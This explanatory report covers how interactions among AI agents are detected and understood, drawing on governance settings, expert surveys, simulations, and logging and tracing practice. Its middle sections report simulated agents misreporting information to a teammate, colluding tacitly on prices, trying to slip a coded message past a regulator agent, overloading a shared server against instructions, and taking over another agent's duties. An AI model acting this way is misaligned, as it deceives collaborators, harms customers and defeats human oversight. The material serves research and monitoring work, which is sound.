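# Standard methods for detecting and understanding interactions between AI systems

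## What counts as an interaction between AI systems, and what a standard method is

Two AI systems interact when the behaviour of one changes the behaviour of the other, through a message or something they both use, such as a file or a market price. Methods for detecting and understanding these interactions come from software engineering, statistics, economics and AI safety research. People use them to learn why a group of systems produced a bad result, or whether a group they are about to deploy is likely to produce one. The need is fairly new, because a chatbot that only answers a person has few chances to affect another chatbot. Many companies now run systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and these systems have begun to interact.

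### Agents and the systems they form

Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other systems, so it does not count a model that answers a single prompt as an agent. Two layers of software surround the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input, and the scaffold gives the model access to tools, files or a memory. Here, a system "plans" if it produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person, whether or not the system has an inner life.

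Most agents that organisations now deploy run on large language models, which are programs that are trained on text and can write, reason through a problem and call other software. The loop is older than these models and is not limited to them. Chess engines and self-driving cars have one, and so does a learning program that sets a shop's prices, tracks the sales and sets the prices again.

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that affect one another's behaviour, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. The agents can all run from the same specification. Each running copy has its own context and counts as an agent, so ten copies of one assistant are ten agents.

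The words "whether or not anyone designed them" matter in practice. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations rarely build systems of deliberately connected agents. Coding tools were an exception, since some of them start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Assistants working for different employees also interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. The consultation covered a small selection of firms in a fast-moving market, but it suggests that an organisation that lists only the connections it intended will miss accidental ones.

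Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that nobody designed or instructed any member to produce and that tests of individual members do not show. If one agent invents a figure and three others copy it, the copying is an interaction but may not be emergent, because a good test of the first agent might have caught the invention. If four agents each pass their tests but drift, over many rounds of adapting to one another, into a reading of the task that nobody intended, the drift is emergent, because no test of a single agent would have shown it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Gradient Institute, 2025) makes the general point that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe.

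### Messages, shared surroundings and common causes

The behaviour of two agents can become linked in three ways, and an observer who sees only that their behaviour changed together cannot tell which of the three ways linked it.

Direct messages and handoffs are the most visible interactions. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes a short, accurate summary of the request to a booking agent, but the summary gives neither a departure airport nor a cabin class. The booking agent assumes what is usually right for the company's business travelers, that the passenger is an executive leaving from head office, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither agent received a false statement; the error arose because information was lost in the handoff.

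Agents can interact without exchanging messages when one changes something that another reads, such as a file, a calendar, a price or a queue of jobs waiting for the same computer. An agent that floods the queue slows every other agent using it, and those agents may respond by retrying, which lengthens the queue further. Logs of messages between agents would not record this interaction.

Common causes can make agents act alike without influencing each other. For example, two trading agents at rival firms might sell the same share within a second of each other because both have read the same profit warning. Two document-checking agents might miss the same forged invoice because they run on the same model and have the same weaknesses. The second case is an example of shared-model dependence, the tendency of agents built on the same or similar models to make the same errors at the same time.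 This becomes more of a problem as more organisations rent their models from the same few developers.

Two agents interact if the second would have acted differently had the first acted differently, with everything else unchanged. The booking agent meets this test, since a fuller summary would have led it to book a different ticket, and so do the agents waiting in the queue. The two document checkers don't, because repairing one would not help the other catch the errors it misses. Their failures have a common cause, which is not strictly an interaction. Common causes still belong in the subject, partly because they are the main rival explanation whenever agents seem to be coordinating, and partly because they can do just as much harm. A company that relies on two checkers to catch each other's mistakes loses that safeguard if both miss the same ones, whether or not the checkers communicate.

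Real cases often mix the routes. Several trading agents may begin to sell because of the same news, which is a common cause. Their selling then lowers the price, and other agents respond to the change. Only the later movements required interaction. It may therefore be more useful to ask how much of the outcome would have occurred without interaction than to ask whether the event was an interaction.

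### Who governs the agents

What an investigator can see and change depends heavily on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer might run an agent that sorts incoming claims and passes each one to a second agent for assessment. The insurer sets both agents' objectives and permissions, controls the medium they communicate through, and can alter or stop either agent.

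Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that they have agreed on or that an intermediary has set. For example, sellers' agents and buyers' agents may deal with one another in an online marketplace on the platform's terms. Each firm governs its own agent and has to trust the others to some extent, with the platform's rules supporting that trust. The agents' incentives diverge because sellers' agents seek higher prices than buyers' agents do.

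Open environments have no common authority. For example, a personal assistant agent arranging a repair online may deal with the agent of a tradesman it has no record of. Nobody vouches for either side, so each has to verify what it can and distrust the rest. Any governance comes from participants voluntarily adopting shared standards.

An organisation's setting depends on where it deploys its agents, however simple or advanced they are. An organisation can also misjudge which setting it is in. For example, a firm that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may reasonably believe that it controls the only agent in the conversation. If a customer sends an AI agent instead, the firm does not control that second agent, and failures from the federated or open setting become possible. In such cases, the first detection task is to work out whether the other party is an AI agent.

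### Detecting, understanding and preventing

People often use "managing" interactions between agents to cover three different tasks, and a method that is good at one can be useless for the others.

Detecting an interaction means finding that it changes an outcome somebody cares about. Finding only that agents affect each other is seldom informative, because agents in a working system do so all the time, mostly as their designers intended. Suppose a company connects its chatbot to its booking agent and the number of cancelled tickets triples within a month. A monitor that raises an alarm at this point has detected something, even though it cannot identify what.

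Understanding an interaction means establishing which agents were involved, how they interacted and why. The same pattern can have different explanations. Identical prices at two shops may reflect collusion, or only a rise in wholesale costs that reached both on the same day. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a taxonomy, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion by the agents' incentives. The remedy depends on the explanation. For example, cutting a communication channel does not fix a blind spot that two agents share, and the usual advice in that case is to run them on different models.

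Prevention can succeed without detection or understanding. In the Sydney example, Reid and colleagues describe a version in which the chatbot must fill in a form with fixed fields. Because the fields for airport and cabin class are empty, the booking agent stops and asks for them, and the contractor gets the right ticket without anybody having to notice a pattern of bad bookings or trace its cause. Conversely, an organisation may know exactly which interaction is causing the damage but be unable to prevent it because it lacks the authority to change the other party's agent. This will be common in the federated and open settings.

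The three tasks also require different evidence. Detection requires measurements of how often a method misses real problems and how often it raises false alarms. The natural way to test a claim to understanding is to change the supposed cause and see whether the outcome changes. Prevention requires evidence that harm falls without the system losing more speed or flexibility than the organisation will accept. A product that offers "multi-agent oversight" may have evidence for only one of these tasks.

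### Techniques, guidelines and standards

A method is "standard" in the loose sense when most competent people in a field use it, and in the strict sense when a recognised body has adopted a document that specifies it. For AI agents, the two senses differ enough to cause misunderstanding.

A research technique is a procedure that somebody has described and tried, typically on a few systems under conditions they chose. It may work very well there, but another team that applies it to other agents cannot be sure of getting comparable results, and may not even be measuring the same quantity. A guideline is non-binding advice that carries the authority of its issuer, often a government agency or a professional group. Guidelines tend to describe what an organisation should achieve, such as being able to trace an agent's actions, without specifying how to measure success.

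A consensus standard is a document that a standards body such as ISO or IEEE adopts after its members have worked through drafts and objections. The body must deal seriously with sustained opposition, but the decision need not be unanimous. A standard for a test method should be exact enough that two competent laboratories testing the same system get the same result within a stated margin. Most consensus standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them.

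The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's agency for measurement science and technical standards, not a regulator. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI systems and leads NIST's work on standards for agents. Under the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, so a NIST document about agents is usually a guideline in the sense above.

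Techniques and guidelines make up much of what practitioners now have for studying interactions. Reid and colleagues say the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill include how to evaluate multi-agent systems and how to identify agents.

### How experts rank the risk

How much priority this work deserves depends partly on how serious the danger is, and the broadest recent evidence on that is a survey of expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three. One of the 24 was "multi-agent risks", which covered conflict and collusion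 arising from agents' incentives, and cascading failures and security weaknesses arising from the way agents are connected.

The experts rated only those risks in which they claimed expertise. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

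The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information as the five most severe risks. Multi-agent risks were not in that group, nor among the five risks picked most often when all the experts, whatever their field, could name three top concerns. Even with pragmatic measures in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Only five risks stayed above 10%, and multi-agent risks were not among them, so their estimate was between 5% and 10%. Unfamiliarity does not explain these results, because 109 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, making it the ninth most common of the 24 specialisms.

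These percentages are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel of AI risk specialists may be more worried than other experts and has no proven record in forecasting. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security instead rated how promising different lines of research are, multiplying the importance of each by its tractability. Research on multi-agent interactions ranked consistently high. The two results are compatible, because research may be able to make progress on a danger even if it is not the gravest one.

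The 24 categories in the Delphi ranking overlap, but the study had to treat them as separate. If a group of agents carries out a cyberattack, an expert could reasonably count the harm under cyberattacks and leave little for the multi-agent category. One participant described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another chose the loss of human agency as a top concern and named interaction among millions of agents as a likely cause, through patterns that nobody intended in a system people depended on too heavily to switch off.

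## Why systems that behave well alone can misbehave together

When an agent is tested alone, the tester usually supplies the inputs, and the agent's outputs don't affect later inputs. When agents work together, each agent's output becomes part of the others' input, so the group can reach situations that no tester thought to include. Testing one agent also doesn't show whether it fails on the same cases as another, which matters when one has to catch the other's mistakes. Six mechanisms can cause problems that these tests miss: feedback loops, errors passed from one agent to the next, correlated errors, conformity, mutual adaptation and overuse of a shared resource.

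Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues. It describes three kinds of failure. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to achieve it together, are in conflict when their goals differ and the struggle leaves them worse off than a settlement would, and collude when they cooperate at the expense of others. It also lists seven risk factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that its members lack) and multi-agent security. The six mechanisms are narrower than these risk factors. For example, a feedback loop is one kind of destabilising dynamic, and the spread of an error from agent to agent is one kind of network effect.

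Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran many of the experiments on these mechanisms. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, they simulated fifteen kinds of group failure, running most conditions three to ten times. The models they name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Their results are therefore better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it happens in deployed systems.

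### Feedback loops

A feedback loop forms when an agent's output passes through other agents and returns to it as a later input. The system settles down if each trip around the loop shrinks a disturbance, but if each trip enlarges it, even a tiny disturbance keeps growing.

Two booksellers on Amazon provided a clear example in April 2011. Both offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book whose used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, reported that the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91 when a colleague went to buy one. Eisen watched the listings and found that one seller, profnath, set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

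Both sellers were evidently using pricing software, and each rule made some business sense. Profnath's rule kept its copy slightly cheaper than any other. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered, so it would have needed to charge more than profnath did.

One full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. The recorded prices fit this closely. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price at the time of the discovery as $2,198,177.95. Two rounds raise that to about $3,536,675, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of the following day. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Climbing from a price like that to the peak takes 51 rounds, or about seven weeks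 at one round a day, so somebody had plenty of time to notice.

In general, if one program multiplies its rival's price by *a* and the other multiplies by *b*, prices keep rising whenever *a* × *b* is greater than 1. Because profnath's program multiplied by 0.9983, any markup by its rival above about 0.17% would have made prices rise. A test of either program against a fixed price would have missed this, because the repeated increases occur only when each program responds to the other. Against a rival price fixed at $100, profnath's program would set its price at $99.83, bordeebook's would set its price at $127.06, and neither would change it again. Two copies of profnath's program would have slowly lowered the price.

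These programs followed fixed rules and were much simpler than the agents that companies now deploy. A price ceiling in either one would have stopped the price increases. Feedback loops with more participants are harder to spot, as in the 2010 flash crash, when automated selling of US shares triggered more automated selling.

### Errors that travel along handoffs

The Sydney booking went wrong because a single handoff lost information. In a longer chain, the losses accumulate. If each handoff preserves a given detail 90% of the time, the detail survives three handoffs only about 73% of the time, even though each agent would score 90% on its own.

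Huang and colleagues tested this with a chain of three agents that turned a technical product report into an advertisement. An engineer agent interpreted the report, a designer agent wrote copy from that interpretation, and a product manager agent polished the copy. Only the engineer saw the report. GPT-5 then compared the advertisement with the report and scored the drift in meaning from 1 (fully factual) to 10 (fabricated). They ran the chain three times for each of five products. The products' average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33, which indicates missing constraints to serious inaccuracies. Of 61 individual distortions, 32 were omissions and 24 were exaggerations. Only two were inventions. The chain probably didn't cause all the distortion, because advertising copy tends to exaggerate anyway, and Huang and colleagues did not have a single agent write the same advertisements for comparison.

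Chains of AI systems do better when something checks the work between steps. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to assess the output.

The first agent in a chain can also guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o four unclear requests, such as a trip from New York to "Springfield", the name of many American towns. On its own, the model asked for clarification or pointed out the ambiguity each time. They then ran each request three times with the model in a travel or trading pipeline. The first agent never asked for clarification. It picked a Springfield, or treated an order for Apple shares as an order to buy when the request didn't say whether to buy or sell.

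This is the clearest case in the study of a model that does well alone and badly in a system, but the comparison changed two things at once, because the model in the pipeline had both a role and other agents to work with. The first agent reads the user's words before any other agent has acted, so its role instructions may explain its silence. A fairer control would give a single agent the same role instructions with no other agents downstream.

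An agent in the middle of a chain may also have a reason to distort what it passes on. In another of the simulations, one drone knew the value of every square on a map and told a second drone which squares to explore. The first drone's main objective was to raise the team's score, and its second was to raise its own. It misreported values in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. Huang and colleagues call the misreporting strategic, and the drone did often keep the valuable squares for itself. However, they didn't test the drone without its second objective, and they counted every mismatch between reported and actual values, so some of the 72 may have been copying errors.

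### Correlated errors

Two document checkers that run on the same model can miss the same forged invoice because they share that model's weaknesses. Different models can also share weaknesses, because they learn from similar data by similar methods.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. Their best-known figure comes from 71 models that answered 14,042 four-option questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed on 42% of shared errors, compared with 12.7%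 expected by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Random choice is a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so even models with nothing in common except competence would agree more often than one time in three. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, because models that agreed on the true answer would count as sharing an error. Neither point makes voting more reliable, though, because a wrong answer that every model chooses wins the vote regardless of why they chose it.

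Kim and colleagues did not test voting, but their figure shows one way it can become less reliable. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and, for simplicity, fail independently of one another. On 1,000 four-option questions, about 96 will have exactly one model right and two wrong. If the two wrong models choose at random among the wrong options, they will agree on 32 of these questions and outvote the right answer. On the other 64, all three models will give different answers, so the user can see that something is wrong. If the wrong models instead agree 60% of the time, they will outvote the right answer on about 58 of the 96 questions, and only 38 will end in a three-way split. The number of correct majorities stays the same, but the user gets a warning much less often.

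Voting works less well when models tend to fail on the same questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested share-trading signals from three models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and reports a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time, which implies that each model alone was right about 60% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, so using three models instead of one added essentially nothing to accuracy.

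By a standard formula, *n* voters whose errors have correlation *c* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent voters. Three voters with a correlation of 0.96 are equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The result can never exceed 1/*c*, so adding voters soon helps very little, even at low correlations. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, which are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

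That limit concerns how much the share of votes varies from question to question, so a committee equivalent to only ten voters may still be right almost always. *Odds Law* also derives the error rate that a very large committee approaches, which is the proportion of questions on which the members' shared influences make each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, the majority of a large enough committee is almost always right. If 5% of questions are of this kind, the majority will still get about 5% wrong, however many similar members join.

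A committee of models can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the single model, since nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked.

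An organisation can correct for some of the effects of correlated errors if it measures the correlations first. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then uses it to choose how many approvals a committee should require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it.

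Using a single model to grade the others' answers, instead of a vote, has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

### Conformity

Conformity can lead agents that began with different answers to agree on the same wrong one. When one agent states a view, others count it as evidence and come to agree. The next agent then treats their agreement as further evidence, so confidence grows without any new information.

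Huang and colleagues had ten agents judge a false news story over five rounds, and a summary agent gave the verdict. Seven of the ten searched popular outlets, where the story was getting a lot of attention. The other three checked specialist sources that contained the correction. The summary agent was not told to follow the majority, but its final verdict was wrong in six of ten runs. The setup made this fairly likely because the seven agents based their confidence on a source's prestige and audience. The experiment therefore built in a mistaken majority and tested only whether the summary agent would resist it.

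A second experiment varied who was in the majority. Agents debated whether a phone's overheating called for a slower processor or a software patch, and the patch was the right answer. When seven "analysts" favoured the slower processor and three "engineers" favoured the patch, a moderator that began on the engineers' side switched to the analysts' side in all four runs. With the numbers reversed, a moderator that began with the wrong view moved to the right one in three runs out of four. Following the majority is often sensible for an agent with no evidence of its own, but it goes wrong when the majority's members all relied on the same poor source, which a count of opinions doesn't reveal.

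Deferring to one agent can do as much harm as deferring to many. Huang and colleagues built a five-agent chain for planning medical treatment, in which the second agent recommended the plan that followed clinical guidelines and the third, a biased "senior clinician", recommended a worse one. The last two agents, which audited and summarised, chose the right plan in all ten runs when their instructions didn't mention the clinician's standing. When the instructions emphasised the clinician's experience, they chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though the same instructions warned that authorities may be mistaken. This shows that a line or two of a prompt can reverse the outcome, but it doesn't provide an error rate for medical systems in general.

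### Mutual adaptation

In mutual adaptation, each agent changes its behaviour in response to what the others have been doing, unlike the booksellers, whose rules stayed the same while the prices changed. The group may settle into a pattern that nobody chose, even if each agent's adjustment is sensible given the behaviour it faces.

Pricing shows why such a pattern can last. Huang and colleagues simulated three sellers of identical goods, each with a cost of 10 per sale. The lowest price won the sale, and sellers that tied for lowest shared the profit. If all three charge 15, each earns about 1.67 per round. A seller that drops to 14 takes the whole sale and earns 4. But if its rivals then cut their prices to nearly 10, it earns almost nothing in later rounds, for a total of about 4 over ten rounds, compared with 16.7 if all three had stayed at 15. Sellers that learn to expect retaliation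 may therefore keep prices high without agreeing to. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is difficult to distinguish from innocent reasons for high prices.

The sellers in the simulation could also send each other messages, and their instructions said nothing about cooperating. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices trended upward over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also advised the sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they further gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking persona. Five runs per condition are too few to show that the persona mattered, because the difference between zero and three could be chance.

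How readily agents take on each other's jobs seems to depend on the model. In a simulated warehouse, one agent picked items from shelves and a faster one packed them, and each lost points while idle. The packer took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never with GPT-4o-mini. The packer's help may be an improvement if the designer separated the jobs only to keep goods moving, but it would defeat a separation meant to stop one agent from controlling the whole process.

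Agents also sometimes fail to adapt. Huang and colleagues asked one agent to pass a secret number to another while a third, acting as a regulator, blocked anything resembling a number. In each of ten runs, the pair had ten rounds to develop a code and received feedback after each round, but they never succeeded. Their hints were either so plain that the regulator could block them or too vague for the other agent to decode. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even when it was new, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models could do.

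### Overuse of a shared resource

When agents share a limited resource, such as computing power, each gets the full benefit of taking more, while the resulting shortage affects all of them. A limit that every agent respects when tested alone can therefore fail when the agents are deployed together.

Huang and colleagues simulated five agents sharing a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests totaled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by the square of the ratio of 20 to the total. If each agent asks for 4 units, each gets 4. If one then asks for 8, the total is 24, and the server grants about 69% of each request. That agent gets 5.6 units and the others get 2.8 each, for a combined 16.7 units instead of 20. If all five ask for 8, the total is 40, the server grants a quarter of each request, and each agent gets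 2.

Under these rules, an agent that cares only about its own share does best by asking for 8 whatever the others do. Being more intelligent doesn't remove that incentive, and a better reasoner might find it sooner. In the simulation, the agents had instructions to avoid overloading the server and received a report on the damage after each round, but they overloaded it under every version of the instructions.

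A few agents can also end up controlling a shared resource. In another simulation, three agents, A, B and C, queued for one processor. Each job had two stages and needed a total of ten hours, but only twenty hours were cheap. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. A did this in four of six trials, always favouring C over B. When moving another agent cost nothing, A and C tended to take turns until the cheap hours ran out, leaving B unable to afford its job.

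Huang and colleagues treat this as monopolisation, but although the alliance was unfair to B, it finished two jobs that the plain queue would have left undone. If the three agents had kept to the queue, their first stages would have used up 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none of them could have afforded the second stage at the higher price. A monitor would therefore have flagged the alliance if it checked only for unequal access, but approved it if it checked only for finished work.

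### When mechanisms combine

The mechanisms that cause misbehavior can reinforce one another in a large system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, looks for combinations that would harm a large part of society, which it calls systemic risks. It works through two scenarios. In the first, AI agents run an electricity grid. Trading agents follow one another into the same trades and collude tacitly, and mixing different kinds of agents makes prices chaotic. The agents may also develop their own ways of communicating. In the second, interactions among agents in a welfare system end up amounting to social scoring of citizens.

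Such harm can be sudden, like a blackout, or slow, like the growing polarisation that Darius and colleagues attribute partly to the interaction of media, ranking algorithms and public opinion. A slow change is harder to catch because no single day looks unusual. The scenarios are based on reasoning rather than experiments, so they suggest what to look for but not how likely it is.

The usual advice for reducing correlated errors is to use different models. Variety makes it less likely that all the agents fail on the same case, but it also creates combinations of behaviour that nobody has tried, as happened when the two booksellers' different programs interacted.

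### What reduced the failures

Huang and colleagues argue that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these group failures. Most of the safeguards they tried changed instructions, and a few changed the rules or who saw what. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Setting | Change | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents share a server | Instructions put avoiding overload ahead of the agent's own results | 3 for each set of instructions | Less overload, but it never disappeared |
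| Three agents divide up a project with three required steps | A warning that the project fails if any step goes unclaimed | 3 for each version | All 3 runs failed when two of the steps paid badly |
| Three agents queue for a processor | An $80 fee for moving another agent forward | 6 trials in all | The alliance lasted for one exchange, and fewer runs ended in monopolisation |
| Three agents with conflicting customs plan a festival | The summary agent proposes compromises | 3 with and 3 without | All 3 runs reached agreement, against 1 of 3 without |
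| One agent divides a market report among three others | Only the dividing agent sees the user's request | 9 with and 9 without | Less duplicated work, but some in every run |

Changing the instructions helped in some cases but did not remove the underlying incentive. The fee changed the cost of forming an alliance, so it is closer to a real remedy for that kind of failure, though a designer would have to find the right fee for each system. The mediator's success is weaker evidence than it appears, because the summary agent helped write the settlement and also awarded the scores that decided whether the others had agreed. An independent judge, or a check that the festival plan met each group's stated conditions, would have provided better evidence.

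Remedies for different mechanisms can also conflict. Letting every agent read the original document should reduce the loss of detail along a chain, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but it takes more computing. In their market-report experiment, however, the agents duplicated more work when all of them could see the original request. A designer who gives every agent the source should therefore check for repeated work as well as lost detail.

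## Mapping the system and recording who affected whom

To find these failures, investigators need to know which agents can affect one another and what each agent did. They first draw the system's boundary, then list the agents and the resources they share, map the links between them, and decide what to record. Finally, they check that the records can explain an episode that somebody already understands.

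### Drawing the boundary

A good way to set the system's boundary is to start with an outcome that somebody cares about, such as a ticket or an insurance payment, and work backwards to include everything that could have changed it, from agents and files to the people who approve steps. Reid and colleagues list the choice of boundary as an open problem in evaluating multi-agent systems, because agents and links can change during deployment. The boundary therefore needs a date and a rule for when to redraw it, such as whenever an agent gets access to a new folder.

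If a vendor runs an agent for an organisation, Reid and colleagues treat it as one agent that the vendor and organisation deploy jointly. A customer's own agent is separate and belongs on the map even if nobody at the organisation can inspect it.

The list of agents should come from the running system as well as from design documents. Some agents start others, and these sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Each running copy of an agent needs its own line in the list.

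The list of resources covers whatever more than one agent reads or writes, including files, calendars, queues and stored memories. One speaker in a set of NIST abstracts on AI incidents (2026) advises incident responders to list models, training data, agents' tools and vector stores (databases that agents search by meaning) during the preparation phase. The speaker also advises setting up prompt logs before an incident, since logs started afterward won't contain the prompts that led to it.

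### Building the interaction graph

An interaction graph shows agents and shared resources as points and the influences between them as arrows. If a chatbot sends a request to a booking agent, an arrow runs from the chatbot to the booking agent. If one assistant writes to a calendar and another reads it, an arrow runs from the first assistant to the calendar and another from the calendar to the second assistant. Giving the calendar its own point keeps the graph readable by reducing the number of arrows. If twenty assistants all read and write one calendar, the graph needs 40 arrows, while joining every pair of assistants in both directions would take 380.

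Each arrow should have a label giving the channel, what it carries and who controls it. Each agent should have a label naming its underlying model. A shared model should not be drawn as an arrow, because it is a common cause of the agents' behavior, not an interaction between them.

Two versions of the graph are worth building, one from permissions and one from records. The first shows what each agent may read, write or call, and the second shows what the agents did over a period such as a month. Arrows found only in the first version are unused routes, which the organisation may be able to close. Arrows found only in the second are links that nobody listed, such as two employees' assistants editing the same document.

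Reid and colleagues recommend a graph of this kind so that human overseers can see how information flows between agents. Analysts can also search it for circular paths, which make feedback loops possible. However, an arrow shows only that information could pass or did. When analysts later assign causes, they examine whether the receiving agent would have acted differently without that information.

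### What each record should contain

Reid and colleagues call for a log of the full chain of execution, covering each agent's actions, handoffs, state changes and intermediate outputs, and the relevant context. The table shows these items as a single record for the booking agent in the Sydney example, with invented details where the example gives none.

| Field | What to record | Sydney booking |
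|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A label for this running copy, not only for its design | Booking agent, copy 14 |
| Responsible party | The agent's owner, and the person the task is for | Travel systems manager; the contractor |
| Parent task | An identifier for the whole task, and one for the step that led to this one | Trip request 0af7; chatbot's handoff b7ad |
| Time | Start and end, and whose clock supplied them | 10:00:06 to 10:00:41, booking server |
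| Message received | The content, or a pointer to where it is | Plain-text request for flights and a hotel in Sydney |
| Inference | What the agent took the message to mean, including gaps it filled | Executive, leaving from head office |
| Action | The tool call or handoff, with its result | Bought a business-class fare |
| Resource read or written | The name and version of each one | Read travel policy, version 7; wrote a new booking |
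| Model version | The model that answered, and the version of the agent's instructions | Model release of 3 June; instructions, version 12 |

Without the inference field, the log would show an accurate request followed by a wrong ticket, and an investigator would have to guess what happened in between. Reid and colleagues call recording this field "interpretation logging" and recommend it for finding where a fabrication began. One way to fill it is to make the agent state its assumptions before it acts. The statement suggests where to look but doesn't prove the cause, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it follows.

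A structured handoff, such as the form in the Sydney example, leaves a record of which fields were empty, so the analyst can count how many requests arrived without an airport and how often the booking agent went ahead anyway. With free text, somebody would have to notice what was missing from each message.

Forms can miss assumptions too. The form in the example has no field for the traveler's position, so no empty field would reveal the assumption that the traveler was an executive. The chatbot could also fill a field by guessing. To catch that, the record can include the source of each value. In the example, the contractor supplied the destination, and the chatbot could look up the conference dates online. A value from neither source would need the label "assumed".

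The agent identifier is useless if the agent logs in as a person. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) relays reports from members that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in to email and document systems with partners' credentials, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then attribute the agents' actions to those people. The members are unnamed, and the foundation is a non-profit that maintains and promotes its own online identity standards, but the problem is plausible without survey evidence because a log that holds only a login name cannot be used to distinguish between two users of that login.

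The foundation's main recommendation is to give agents their own credentials, linked to both the software and the person or organisation they act for, and to record that link in every log entry. Reid and colleagues add that the identifier must distinguish between running copies of the same agent, and that an agent serving several people needs a record of who requested each task.

### Linking records across handoffs

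Each agent's log may be complete and still be hard to combine with the others. The usual solution is a trace identifier, a random number that the first system attaches to a task and every later one passes on. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the World Wide Web Consortium, sets a standard format for web requests. A line in the header of each request looks like this:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

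The long number identifies the whole task, and the shorter one identifies the caller's current operation. The first two digits give the version of the format, and the last two show whether the caller may have recorded the request. If the booking agent receives this line from the chatbot and then calls an airline's system, it keeps the long number and replaces the shorter one with a number for its own operation. A search for the long number finds the records of every agent that took part, and the shorter numbers show which operation called which.

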